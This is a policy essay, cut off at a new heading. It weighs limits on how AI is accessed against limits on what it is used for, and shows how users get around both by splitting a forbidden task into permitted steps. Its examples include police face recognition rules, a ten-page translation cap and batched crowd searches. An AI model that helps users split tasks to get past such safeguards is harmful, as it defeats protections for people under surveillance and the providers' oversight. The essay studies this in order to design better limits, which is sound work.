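# Limiting AI by how it is accessed or by what it is used for, when users can split the task

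## Limits on access and limits on purpose

AI providers and governments restrict AI systems in two main ways. They limit how people reach a system, as when a provider refuses live video, requires a person to approve each action, or keeps the model on its own servers. They also limit what people use the system for, as when a contract rules out mass surveillance. Company policies, laws and military contracts now contain both kinds of limit, often in the same list. A user can sometimes get around either kind by doing a forbidden task in permitted steps and joining the results. This is called splitting, or task decomposition. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of the same name, lists it among the ways around current safeguards.

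### One capability under two limits

Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown face with a database of known ones and returns the closest matches, ranked by similarity. Suppose a city council worries about how police might use this software at demonstrations. It could forbid using the software on live video, or it could forbid using it to track protesters.

Detroit has adopted a version of each. The city's police arrested Robert Williams after a false face recognition match, and he sued and settled. The settlement, which accompanies the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), binds the city to a police directive on face recognition. Officers may not run the software on live or recorded video, whoever shot it, or search for people "based solely on" their political views or their part in a lawful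 event. A later clause allows searches on still images, "including still images captured from video", so officers may extract a frame from a video and search that. The earlier text, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), allowed still images without mentioning video in the corresponding passage, so the revision settled a doubt in the officers' favor.

In their simplest forms, the two limits sort police work like this:

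| What the police do | Allowed under "no live video"? | Allowed under "no tracking of protesters"? |
|---|---|---|
| Match faces in a live feed from a march, to name the marchers | No | No |
| Search photographs of the march the next day, to name the marchers | Yes | No |
| Scan a live feed from a train station for a missing child | No | Yes |
| Search a photograph of a robbery suspect | Yes | Yes |
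| Follow the march's leaders with drones and license plate readers, without face matching | Yes | No |

A ban on using AI to analyze live video stops the police from using it to search for a missing child, but still lets them identify protesters from recordings the next day. A ban on using AI to track protesters prevents that identification and still allows the search.

Both the good and the bad uses have real examples. Zalnieriute recounts in *Power and Protest* that police in India credited face recognition with identifying 3,000 missing children in New Delhi in four days, and that South Wales Police scanned over 50,000 faces at mass gatherings in 2019 and picked out nine people for arrest. ICNL, a nonprofit that works on the law of assembly, reports that police in Phoenix followed the leaders of a peaceful Black Lives Matter protest for hours with cameras, license plate readers and drones,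 waiting for a pretext to arrest them. If a purpose limit applies to only one technology, people can still pursue the same purpose with others. Detroit's clause on political activity, for example, covers only searches with face recognition, so it would not have applied to the Phoenix operation.

How much the word "live" matters depends on what the police want to do. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes a private camera network that can alert its operators when someone on a watch list passes a camera. It also keeps recordings for 30 days, which the operators can search for each appearance of a face to trace a person's movements across the city. An official needs the live alert to intercept someone on the way to a march, but can use the recordings to list who marched.

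### What the two terms mean

A capability is something a system can do, such as matching faces or writing code, regardless of who asks and why. An interface limit restricts how people reach a capability: how fast, how often, with how much independence, with which tools and inputs, and on whose machines. A purpose limit restricts what people use a capability for, however they reach it. An inspector applies an interface limit by looking at the exchange between the user and the system, but applying a purpose limit requires finding out what the user is trying to do, and often what the user does afterward.

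OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) set a clear interface limit by forbidding use of the company's services for "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. On its own, this ban doesn't cover identifying people in yesterday's footage, but other items in the same policy, such as a ban on monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorization, would rule out many uses of that footage. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* limits the purpose instead. It forbids tracking people without their consent, whether in real time or "through analysis of previously collected data", so waiting a day to analyze the footage doesn't avoid the ban.

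A purpose limit can also still apply when a task passes from one person to another. OpenAI bans the use of its models' outputs to train substitutes for those models, and the ban applies even to a user who only prepares the training data for someone else. It also covers outputs that a user first obtained for another reason and later supplied for training. At least on paper, users cannot avoid the ban by dividing the work among several people or spreading it over several months.

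Many real limits mix the two kinds. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Prohibitive Uses* forbids face recognition on live video "unless there is an imminent threat to life or at risk individuals". Enforcing the ban itself doesn't require asking about motives, but applying the exception does, and whoever enforces the rule has to judge whether the threat was real.

### What interface limits restrict

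Interface limits differ in which part of the access they narrow. Six kinds cover most of the current examples.

- Speed: Microsoft, in its code of conduct for business customers of its AI services, forbids "real-time or near real-time identification" of people without their valid consent. The words "near real-time" keep a customer from escaping by adding a few seconds' delay.
- Volume: Anthropic may throttle the account of a user whom it suspects of breaking its policy, which cuts how much that user can do in a given period. A provider could equally set a ceiling for everyone, say 50 face searches a day.
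- Autonomy: OpenAI forbids the automation of "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", with employment, credit and policing among the areas. An older version, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas preserves, had "decisions" where the current one has "actions". The new text adds transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's rights or safety.
- Tools: Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* covers agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software. Users may not have them operate face recognition programs or websites.
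- Input type: Detroit's police may search with a photograph and may not search with a video.
- Place of deployment: in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company undertakes to run its models for the US military only in the cloud and not on edge devices, meaning local hardware such as a drone.

OpenAI's change in wording on autonomy matters for task splitting because the broader wording also brings preparatory steps under review if they materially affect someone. An agent that files forms, moves money and closes accounts can do serious harm before it reaches anything its operator would call a decision. If the limit covered only decisions, the operator would have a reason to label everything before the final step as preparation.

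Limits on an AI system's autonomy and tools, however they are worded, don't stop a willing person from doing the remaining step by hand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a risk analysis from October 2026, summarizes the case for such limits as "high capability ≠ high autonomy", meaning that a system can analyze a problem and recommend an action without any authority to carry it out. But it also warns that people and other software can turn a model's outputs into actions when the model itself has no access to anything.

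The same phrase can also describe different kinds of limit. A rule against "live video" limits speed if recorded footage is still allowed, but limits input type if recorded footage is banned too. Detroit banned both, then partly loosened the limit by allowing single frames.

### Limits on users and limits on the model

Two other kinds of restriction often appear in the same documents. One is a user limit, which restricts who may use a system. Microsoft's code bars state and local police in the United States from using its services for face recognition, whether live or not and whatever the crime. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sketches how a developer might run such a limit for models with dangerous uses. The developer writes down which use cases deserve access, gathers evidence on whether an applicant's use fits, and checks the applicant's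 identity and trustworthiness, much as a bank does with a new customer. The developer considers purpose mostly when the user applies, so an approved user can still later use the model for something else.

A limit on model capability changes what the system can do for anyone. *Structured access* (2022) gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which limits capability, or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. It could also set an interface limit (a doctor must approve every medical answer before a patient reads it) or a pure purpose limit (anyone may use the model, but not for diagnosis).

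Of these four, removing the medical text is the most robust against splitting. A model that never learned medicine will not diagnose anyone, however the user divides the task, though the user may find another model that did. Medical students and hospital translators also lose the model's help. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, meaning that restricting a capability may cut legitimate use by more than it cuts misuse. They support such restrictions only where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short, and the restriction can be well targeted. Most everyday capabilities do not meet these conditions, so providers leave them in place and argue about access and purpose.

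### Why general-purpose models sharpen the choice

A developer who builds software for one task, such as ranking job applicants, knows what customers will use it for and usually works with them on the details. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of what customers will do with it. One model can screen tenants, draft contracts and write children's stories, and each use has its own risks and its own body of law. The paper compares the developer to telephone makers, whom the law does not hold liable for crimes that people organize by phone.

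With no shared purpose to regulate, lawmakers who target the model itself rely on its technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues grant that these are easy to define and measure, but call them poor proxies for harm. Their criticism applies only in part to interface limits, which are much closer to the user. Whether a person reviews a loan refusal affects the applicant more than the number of operations in a training run does. But with interface limits too, officials who cannot list the uses are tempted to regulate something they can count.

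The provider has a similar problem, because it sees requests but rarely learns their purpose. A request to sort a table of names, dates and places looks the same whether it comes from a wedding planner or from a police unit compiling a list of marchers. Even when the provider can see the whole operation, how to classify it may depend on the purpose. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI declines to draw a line between offensive and defensive uses, arguing that the same capability can count as either, depending on "its purpose, context, and intended effects". A general-purpose model also makes tasks easier to split, since one system can perform many of the steps and help to join them.

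### Does the limit still prevent the outcome?

Evaluating a limit requires knowing whether it still prevents the intended outcome when users can split the task. That depends partly on how hard it is for users to combine the pieces and how soon they need the result. Leaving task-splitting aside, each kind of limit has an obvious argument in its favor.

Interface limits are easy to check. A log shows whether the file was a photograph or a video, and whether a person approved the action before it went through, so nobody has to infer the user's purpose. A provider can often build the limit into the product, and Wang and colleagues concede that regulating through technology suits cases where the goal is to make something "impossible rather than merely illegal". Sometimes much of the harm comes from the mode of access itself. America Under Watch, a report from Georgetown Law, singles out face recognition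 on live video because it can secretly identify whole crowds, which may deter people from assembling at all, an effect that searching one photograph of one suspect does not have.

However, rules that restrict a particular technique are easy to get around. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to induce mutations, and got crops with commercially desirable traits that may carry comparable or greater risks. The producers switched methods rather than splitting a task, but splitting also exploits rules that are defined by method.

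Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023 and nine in 2025. The ban on video, an interface limit, cannot account for the whole drop because it was already in the 2023 directive. The settlement's other terms probably did more. Examiners must now reject a request unless there is reasonable suspicion that the person in the picture had a role in a violent crime or home invasion, and a match plus a lineup identification is no longer enough for an arrest. The first of these terms is a purpose limit, which the department applies through a form and a supervisor's sign-off. The counts do not show how many of the searches avoided would have done harm.

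Purpose limits specify the harm to be prevented, so they cover every route to it, including routes nobody had thought of when the rule was written. In principle, splitting a task does not evade them, because they cover each step taken toward a forbidden end. For reasons like these, Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target uses and consequences, and reserve technical criteria for severe risks that other rules cannot practically handle.

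Violations of these limits can be hard to prove. Detroit's use of the word "solely" could let an officer avoid the limit by giving a second reason for the search. In New Orleans, a city law forbade the use of face recognition as a "surveillance tool", yet officers sent photographs of suspects to the private camera network, whose operator ran the searches. Stanley reports that when a researcher filed complaints with records of those requests, the police department dismissed them on the grounds that asking someone else to search was not a "use" of the technology.

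## When splitting a task defeats a limit, and when it does not

An interface limit forbids some of the steps a user could take to reach a result and allows others. To judge whether the limit still works, a rule-maker needs to know how the steps fit together and how hard it is for a user to get around the forbidden ones.

### A task as a set of steps

In most tasks, the output of one step feeds a later one. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the example of an AI system that books a trip to Paris. The system works out the traveler's dates and preferences, then searches for flights and hotels and checks the visa requirements. It needs the results of both searches and the traveler's profile to find the best combination of prices, and it needs the price and the visa check to book the flight.

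We can find everything such a system can reach by listing what it has at the start, adding the output of every step whose inputs are all on the list, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera calls the finished list the closure, and proves that a plan for reaching a goal exists exactly when the goal is in the closure. An interface limit removes some of the steps, but it makes an outcome impossible only if the outcome is no longer in the closure when we also count everything the user can do by hand or with other tools.

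If a travel company forbids its AI system to book flights, the system can still find the fare and check the visa, and the traveler can then book on the airline's website. If the company instead forbids the system to search for flights, the system can no longer compare prices or book, because both depend on the search. But it can do both again if the traveler supplies a list of flights from another website.

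Checking the steps one at a time does not reveal this. Spera proves that two systems can together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone, if some step needs an output from each. As Spera acknowledges, security researchers have studied this effect for decades, and the proof needs only three capabilities and one joint step. Such steps are common. Spera examined 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, and 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier output. Approving each step separately therefore gives a provider no assurance about the result, and it is hard to see the steps together when a user spreads them over many requests.

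### What splitting costs the user

A way around a limit can exist but take more effort or money than the result is worth. *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning*, by the legal scholar David Schizer, studies this problem in tax law. When a government writes a narrow rule against one tax-saving deal, taxpayers sometimes give up the deal and sometimes change it just enough to escape the rule. Schizer finds that their response often depends on "frictions", meaning constraints from outside tax law, such as transaction costs and accounting rules.

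A user who faces an interface limit makes a similar calculation. The user gains by splitting the task if

B > J + L + pF

Here B is the benefit of the result over the user's best alternative without splitting. J is the joining cost, meaning the money, time and skill needed to combine the steps. L is the value the user loses because the result comes later or is worse. Lost quality is also part of the joining cost, but the formula counts it only in L because it is easier to estimate together with delay. The last term is the expected penalty, the probability p that the user is caught times the penalty F.

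In this invented example, a translation service accepts at most ten pages at a time because it wants publishers to hire human translators for whole books. A publisher could submit a 300-page novel in thirty pieces and save $3,000 compared with hiring a translator. An editor would then have to make the names, terms and tone consistent, which would take 60 hours at $40 an hour. The uneven prose would cost $500 in lost sales. There would also be a 5% chance that the service would notice and close the publisher's account, which would cost $8,000.

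| Invented figures | An editor joins the pieces | An AI agent joins the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Joining cost | $2,400 | $200 |
| Value lost through delay or lower quality | $500 | $500 |
| Expected penalty | $400 | $400 |
| Net gain from splitting | −$300 | $1,900 |

With an editor, splitting costs $3,300 and the publisher obeys the limit. An AI agent that writes the connecting software, keeps a glossary and reassembles the chapters cuts the joining cost to $200. Now the publisher splits, although neither the limit nor the value of the translation has changed. To make the publisher obey again through penalties alone, the service would have to catch it about 29% of the time, or keep the 5% chance of catching it and raise the penalty to $46,000. Either could cost the service more than the limit is worth to it.

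### How AI lowers the joining cost

Research on ordinary office work explains part of this fall. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. For example, a data scientist finds data, analyzes it and drafts a report. If AI does these steps one by one, the data scientist has to check three outputs, but if AI does them as one chain, the data scientist checks only the report. Because the whole chain is checked only once, adding a step takes little extra work, though it raises the risk that something goes wrong along the way. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that firms then redraw the boundaries between tasks to suit the AI. This is a problem for a limit that forbids one named task, because the user can move that task's boundary.

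A user who splits a task risks failure at each step. If an AI system gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. Demirer and colleagues show that steady improvement in AI can therefore have sudden effects, because a longer chain becomes worthwhile only when reliability crosses a threshold. An interface limit might hold for years and then fail within one generation of models, with little warning because evasion had been rare until then.

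The steps of a split task may not need a powerful model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an experiment where relatively small language models did the vast majority of the work on a very long task that researchers had divided into tiny steps. The method works only if someone can find steps simple enough for a model to have a reasonable chance of getting each one right, and the paper leaves open which tasks can't be divided this way. Limiting access to the strongest models has less effect on tasks that can be.

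An interface limit can remain partly effective by interrupting chaining. A rule that requires a person to handle a middle step breaks one chain into two and adds another check. In data on business processes, Demirer and colleagues found that AI did a smaller share of the steps when those suited to it were scattered through the workflow, even after they controlled for the number of such steps. Interruptions evidently matter to firms doing ordinary work, but they may matter less to someone who wants a forbidden result badly enough to skip the checks and accept the errors.

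### The time test

Cheap joining does not help a user whose result arrives too late. Let d be the delay that a ban on live use imposes, meaning how much later the result arrives by the fastest permitted route than it would have arrived live. Let w be the time window, the period within which the result must arrive to be of use. If d is greater than w, the result is worthless on arrival. The user loses the entire benefit, so L equals B, and the condition for splitting becomes

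B > J + B + pF

This cannot hold, because neither the effort of joining the parts nor the expected penalty can be negative. The ban therefore works however easy joining becomes. If the delay d is shorter than the time window w, the user keeps some or all of the benefit, and only the effort of joining and the expected penalty can deter them. The delay from a ban on live use is therefore enough on its own to prevent an outcome only if it exceeds the time window.

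Suppose a shop wants to spot a customer it has barred, and the law forbids face recognition on live video but allows it on photographs. A clerk photographs each person at the entrance and gets the search result two minutes later. If the barred customer stays for ten minutes, the guard still has eight minutes to act, and the ban has made no difference to the outcome. But if the shop wants the door to stay locked when a barred customer reaches for the handle, the lock has to open or stay shut within about three seconds, so a two-minute search is too slow. The software, the ban and the delay are the same in both cases, but the shop has less time to act in the second. EU guidance on live face recognition uses a related test, based on whether the person has probably left the place.

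When the window is very short, a delay of a third of a millisecond can be enough, though it would make no difference to the shop. High-speed traders race to trade at a price that has just gone out of date. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) summarizes a study of such races on the London Stock Exchange, which last 79 microseconds on average and most often between 5 and 10. The American exchange IEX delays incoming stock orders by 350 microseconds so that it can update the prices of certain waiting orders first. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) allowed IEX to use a delay in its new options market too, to protect the firms that post prices there from trades at out-of-date prices.

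Police investigations are at the other extreme. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. State* (2023), the police wanted the contents of two suspects' accounts every 15 minutes for the next 30 days, or up to 2,880 deliveries per account. Live interception requires a wiretap order, which is harder to get than the ordinary search warrants the police had. They argued that the messages would already be in storage, and so no longer live, when Facebook handed them over. Facebook could not deliver any faster, but a 15-minute delay hardly hinders the police in a drug investigation that lasts for weeks. The court rejected the argument and called the arrangement "the functional equivalent of wiretap surveillance".

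The judges also noted that the 15 minutes might shrink as technology improved, and that the state's reasoning would let police avoid the wiretap law by asking a company to wait a few minutes. The same problems affect any ban on live use that names no minimum delay, because it imposes only the delay that current equipment needs, and faster software shortens that. A rule-maker can set a minimum instead, such as 24 hours, but has to base it on how soon the forbidden result would stop being useful.

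### Storage and substitutes

A user who carries out the steps at different times has to keep the first result until the next step. Spera's model assumes that a capability, once obtained, remains available, but real results often expire. If an airline holds a fare for twenty minutes and the visa check takes a day, the traveler has to start the search again.

Rule-makers can make this kind of splitting harder by limiting how long data is kept. The New Jersey police could ask for messages in batches only because Facebook's servers kept them. If a city bans face recognition on live video and also requires camera operators to delete footage within a minute, there is almost nothing to search the next day. The private cameras in New Orleans, by contrast, keep their recordings for 30 days. However, a city that requires deletion also loses footage that could help solve a robbery.

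A user may also get the missing step from somewhere else. Until 2000, the US government made the GPS signal less accurate for civilians to deny precise positions to its adversaries. But a ground station at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) concluded that the spread of such corrections had "significantly undermined" the policy. Making the signal worse would not have helped, because the stations could correct for that too. One network belonged to the US Coast Guard, and the council expected it to give civilians better accuracy than an undegraded GPS signal would. The council recommended ending the degradation immediately. The government did so in May 2000, and according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), the military turned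 to ways of denying the signal in particular regions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, allows a control to be challenged when foreign suppliers offer an item of comparable quality, the item is actually available to the country in question, and there is enough of it to make the control ineffective. A rule-maker can apply the same test to task splitting, but should look for substitutes for the forbidden step as well as for the whole product. For example, a travel company may have the only AI booking system, but if it blocks flight searches, its customers can search on dozens of websites. If the substitutes are poor, users can still split the task, but they lose more value because the quality is lower.

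### Harm in the outcome and harm in the manner of access

Everything so far assumes that the rule-maker wants to prevent a result. Sometimes the result does the harm. A list of everyone who marched in a protest endangers the marchers equally whether the police compiled it live or the next day. In other cases the harm comes from how the AI is accessed. Live cameras that constantly identify people can keep them away from protests, and a loan applicant rejected by software may object that no person considered the application, even if a person would have rejected it too.

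This distinction changes what counts as defeating a limit. Suppose a bank must have an employee consider every refusal, so it lets software do the analysis and has the employee make the final decision. Most applicants get the same answer as before, so the bank has defeated the rule by splitting the task if the rule was meant to reduce refusals. But if the rule was meant to give each applicant a human hearing, it has worked, provided that the employee really considers the case. An employee who approves 500 refusals an hour has about seven seconds for each, so applicants are again refused without a real hearing.

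Splitting can reproduce constant watching in the same way. One look at a suspect's stored messages is an ordinary search, but thousands of looks at 15-minute intervals come close to listening in. One of the trial judges in the New Jersey case called them "tantamount to eavesdropping", and the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the privacy interests were the same as in live interception. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues more broadly that privacy law relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation, and that it ignores intrusions that are minor and frequent. People get used to these intrusions, the norms shift, and the law then permits more. If that is right, a rule-maker worried about constant watching cannot assess each search separately, because the harm comes from their number.

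A ban on live face recognition in a train station leaves the police free to search recordings. But it may still spare travelers the experience of being constantly identified, as long as the police search rarely and only for particular people.

### Limits that only raise costs

Many useful limits can be evaded at a cost, and they work because most people do not want the forbidden result enough to pay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 publishers use the translation service. Splitting would bring 900 of them a benefit of $500 each, 90 a benefit of $2,000 and ten a benefit of $20,000. When splitting costs $3,300, only the ten do it. When AI lowers the cost to $1,100, a hundred do, and the limit still holds back 90% of the publishers. That is tolerable if the service's concern is the total amount of work for human translators. If a single split could cause a disaster, the limit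 had already failed at the higher cost, when the ten publishers with the most to gain split the task.

An experiment on internet censorship suggests that even a free way around a barrier may attract few people. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in China free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, and they kept reading it after the encouragement ended. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the experiment, concludes that censorship works partly by suppressing demand. A barrier that people can get around can thus restrain most of them for a long time, but it may stop doing so once their habits change. Reading the news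 is also a weak comparison for uses of AI that make money, because profit gives people a permanent reason to get around a limit.

The protection that high costs provide can also disappear without any change in the law. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what US federal agents would spend to follow a car secretly for 28 days. Five cars with one agent each would cost $184,800, and a GPS tracker would cost $240, including the time to install and remove it. The high cost of pursuit had kept the police from following most people for weeks, and no statute had needed to forbid it. Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new technique as violating privacy expectations when it cuts the cost of surveillance at least tenfold, though they admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

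Rule-makers could use a similar trigger for interface limits and review a limit whenever the cost of evading it falls sharply. They would have to measure the total cost. In the translation example, the joining cost fell twelvefold, but the total cost of splitting fell only threefold because the lost quality and the expected penalty stayed the same. The threefold drop was still enough to change the publisher's decision.

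### When splitting removes part of the harm

Splitting can also make an activity less harmful, so a limit can do some good even when people get around it. A limit on sugary drinks provides some evidence. In 2012 New York City's Board of Health prohibited restaurants from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces, though a court later overturned the rule. In *Psychologically Informed Implementations of Sugary-Drink Portion Limits*, Leslie John, Grant Donnelly and Christina Roberto tested two ways restaurants might comply. A restaurant could serve a 24-ounce drink as two 12-ounce cups or sell a 16-ounce cup with free refills.

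Splitting a large drink into two cups and splitting it into refills had opposite effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Strategies to Limit Sugary Drinks May Backfire* reports that in an experiment with 623 people, fewer chose the large drink when it came in two cups, although this did not change how much people drank. In another experiment, with 470 people, those who had a drink with refills consumed 44% more calories than those who had a single large drink. The increase was smaller when people had to walk a few steps to get their own refills than when a waiter brought them.

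These were short experiments with cheap drinks, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI. But they suggest that the benefit depends on whether splitting makes people stop and decide again. An AI agent that fetches and joins the next piece unasked is more like the waiter than the walk to the counter, because the user doesn't have to make another decision. Similarly, under Detroit's rule on still images, an officer who has to pick a frame from a video and choose a face in it will probably search for far fewer people than a system that scans everyone who walks past. If software picks the frames and submits every face, the officer no longer has to choose, and the rule protects the crowd much less.

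## Rules, standards and the cost of enforcing each

The New Jersey police lost their case over Facebook messages because the judges considered what the arrangement amounted to, despite the 15-minute delay. If the wiretap law had counted messages as live only for their first ten minutes in storage, the police would probably have won. A time limit like that is a rule, because lawmakers decide its content before people act. A ban on "the functional equivalent" of a wiretap is a standard, whose content judges decide case by case afterward.

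### Fixed facts and open judgments

Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, describes a rule as an instruction to an official to respond in a set way whenever certain easily recognized facts are present. For example, a law might let people make binding contracts at 21. A standard, such as good faith or reasonableness, refers directly to one of the law's aims, so the judge must find the facts and then assess them against that aim.

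Rules restrain biased officials and let people plan, but they fit their purposes badly. An age limit of 21 meant to exclude people too immature to choose freely also shuts out some mature teenagers and admits some immature adults. Lawmakers accept these errors because they expect worse ones from officials who judge each person's maturity. However, some people will look for errors to exploit. Kennedy notes that a rule allows the proverbial "bad man" to "walk the line", doing what the law was meant to stop without breaking its wording. Users do this when they split a prohibited task into requests that the rule allows.

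Whether a word is factual enough for a rule is a matter of degree, and Kennedy adds that it changes over time. When a face search took a day, "live" was factual. Now that software can search a recording seconds after a camera makes it, people can argue about what "live" means, so a ban on live searches that began as a rule has partly become a standard.

Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, splits each legal command into a trigger and a response, either of which can be hard or soft. A $10 fine for any sound above 70 decibels has a hard trigger and a hard response. A requirement that a provider review any account making more than 50 face searches in a day, then take "appropriate" action, has a hard trigger but a soft response, so users know exactly what triggers a review but not what action will follow.

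### Kaplow's calculation

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of when to work out what the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker does most of this work once, in advance. With a standard, people do it when they decide how to act, and a judge does it again if there is a dispute. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, and standards tend to cost more to apply. If the same situation comes up often, the cost of writing a rule is spread over many cases. If situations are rare or all different, the lawmaker would spend effort on cases that never arise.

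Suppose a state wants to stop its police from running whole crowds through face recognition, while leaving them free to search for suspects. It could write a rule, "no more than 20 faces per request", or a standard, "no unreasonably large searches". Both are interface limits on volume, so only the form differs. The rule is cheaper overall if

R + nr < S + ns

Here R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s are the costs of applying each to one request, and n is the number of requests. Since the rule costs more to write and less to apply, it is cheaper when

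n > (R − S) / (s − r)

The following numbers are invented. The rule costs $400,000 to write, because the state has to study how many faces ordinary investigations need, and the standard costs $50,000. Applying the rule costs $5 per request, mostly to count the faces and log the count. Applying the standard costs $75, because an officer has to decide what is reasonable and a reviewer has to check the decision. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 5,000 requests, which is the $350,000 difference in writing costs divided by the $70 difference in cost per request.

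The requests also have to be alike. If robberies, kidnappings and missing children each need a different ceiling, the state has to study each one, and each ceiling must cover enough requests to justify its study. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule with thirty ceilings is still a rule, and it may fit its purpose better than a standard that reviewers apply crudely. But Kennedy warns that many narrow rules produce disputes about which one applies. Thirty ceilings also give a police department thirty labels to choose from when it describes a request.

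Kaplow also considers how people behave before a case reaches a judge. They are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Any officer can apply a limit of 20, but few will ask a lawyer what "unreasonably large" means before a routine search. A rough rule that officers follow may therefore protect crowds better than a precise standard whose meaning they have to guess.

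### When harm escapes through splitting

The calculation so far assumes that the rule does not change how the police make their requests. But a department with 300 faces from a march can send fifteen requests of 20 faces each, and every one obeys the rule. Under the standard, a reviewer who sees all fifteen can treat them as one search and refuse it.

To include this, let x be the share of requests that carry part of a forbidden crowd search past the rule, and y the share that get past the standard. Let H be the harm that each such request does. The rule is better if

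R + n(r + xH) < S + n(s + yH)

Suppose there are 20,000 requests and each one that slips through does $2,000 of harm. When officers have to divide crowds and merge the results by hand, few do, and x is 3%. When an AI agent does it for them, x rises to 10%. The share that gets past the standard is 2% in both cases.

| Invented figures for 20,000 requests | Rule, splitting by hand | Rule, splitting by AI agent | Standard |
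|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $400,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Applying | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Harm that escapes | $1,200,000 | $4,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Total | $1,700,000 | $4,500,000 | $2,350,000 |

The rule was the better choice by $650,000 and is now the worse one by $2.15 million, although neither text has changed. Frequent use no longer helps the rule either. Counting the harm, each request now costs $205 under the rule and $115 under the standard, so the rule falls further behind with every request. This happens whenever

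(x − y)H > s − r

A standard is better than a rule when the extra harm the rule lets through, averaged over all requests, is greater than the money saved by applying the rule instead. If the harm H is small, as with a limit meant to protect a service's revenue, the rule can miss many of the uses it is meant to stop and still be the better choice.

The standard is better here only because the reviewer sees all fifteen requests. If the reviewer sees them one at a time, or different reviewers each see a few, no request for 20 faces will look unreasonably large. The standard then lets through as much harm as the rule and costs the state $1.05 million more. A standard therefore needs aggregation to resist splitting, meaning that someone judges the requests together.

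AI may also make standards cheaper to apply. If a language model could review requests well enough to cut the cost from $75 to $10, the break-even point without any splitting would rise from 5,000 requests to 70,000. AI would then weaken the case for rules both by making them easier to evade and by making judgment cheaper. But this depends on the model reviewing requests about as well as the human reviewer does, even when an officer words a request so that the model will approve it.

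### Interface limits are not always rules

A limit on AI can restrict the interface or the purpose, and either kind can be written as a rule or as a standard. Interface limits may seem like rules and purpose limits like standards because a camera feed is easier to recognize than a motive, but what a limit restricts doesn't determine how it is worded. Kennedy similarly argues that lawmakers can write a law as a rule or as a standard, whether its aim is to deter wrongdoing or to help people make valid contracts.

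| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interface limit | No video input | No identification without a significant delay |
| Purpose limit | No use for credit scoring | No harmful surveillance |

A provider can enforce "no video input" by checking the file type, but a user can get around it by submitting frames. A limit based on "significant delay", a phrase close to one in the EU's AI Act, is harder to game, because a judge can decide that fifteen minutes is too short in a drug investigation. But the judge is still assessing time, and a search the morning after a march comes after a significant delay on almost any reading, even though police can still use it to identify the marchers.

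Splitting a task can also defeat purpose limits written as rules. Suppose a law defines credit scoring as producing a single number that a lender uses to decide on a loan. A lender could ask a model to rate an applicant's income, job security and payment history separately, then add up the ratings in a spreadsheet. The model has arguably not produced a credit score, but the applicant gets the same refusal. A purpose limit covers only the routes to a harm that its definition includes, and a definition precise enough for a rule has to leave some out.

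The standard "no harmful surveillance" would cover someone who tried the equivalent of the lender's trick with cameras, because a judge could look at the whole operation. But it would also leave a shopkeeper unsure whether a camera that recognizes known shoplifters is legal. A provider could hardly build the ban into software without first deciding what counts as harmful, which would turn the standard into a set of the provider's own rules.

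Kennedy observes that each time a judge applies a standard to particular facts, the decision tends to produce a narrow rule. If courts held that a 15-minute wait was too short and a six-hour wait was long enough, police lawyers would start advising their clients to wait six hours. When it is new, a standard may therefore work best against people who split tasks, and it may keep working only if judges remain willing to look at the whole arrangement.

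### Why planners make rare cases common

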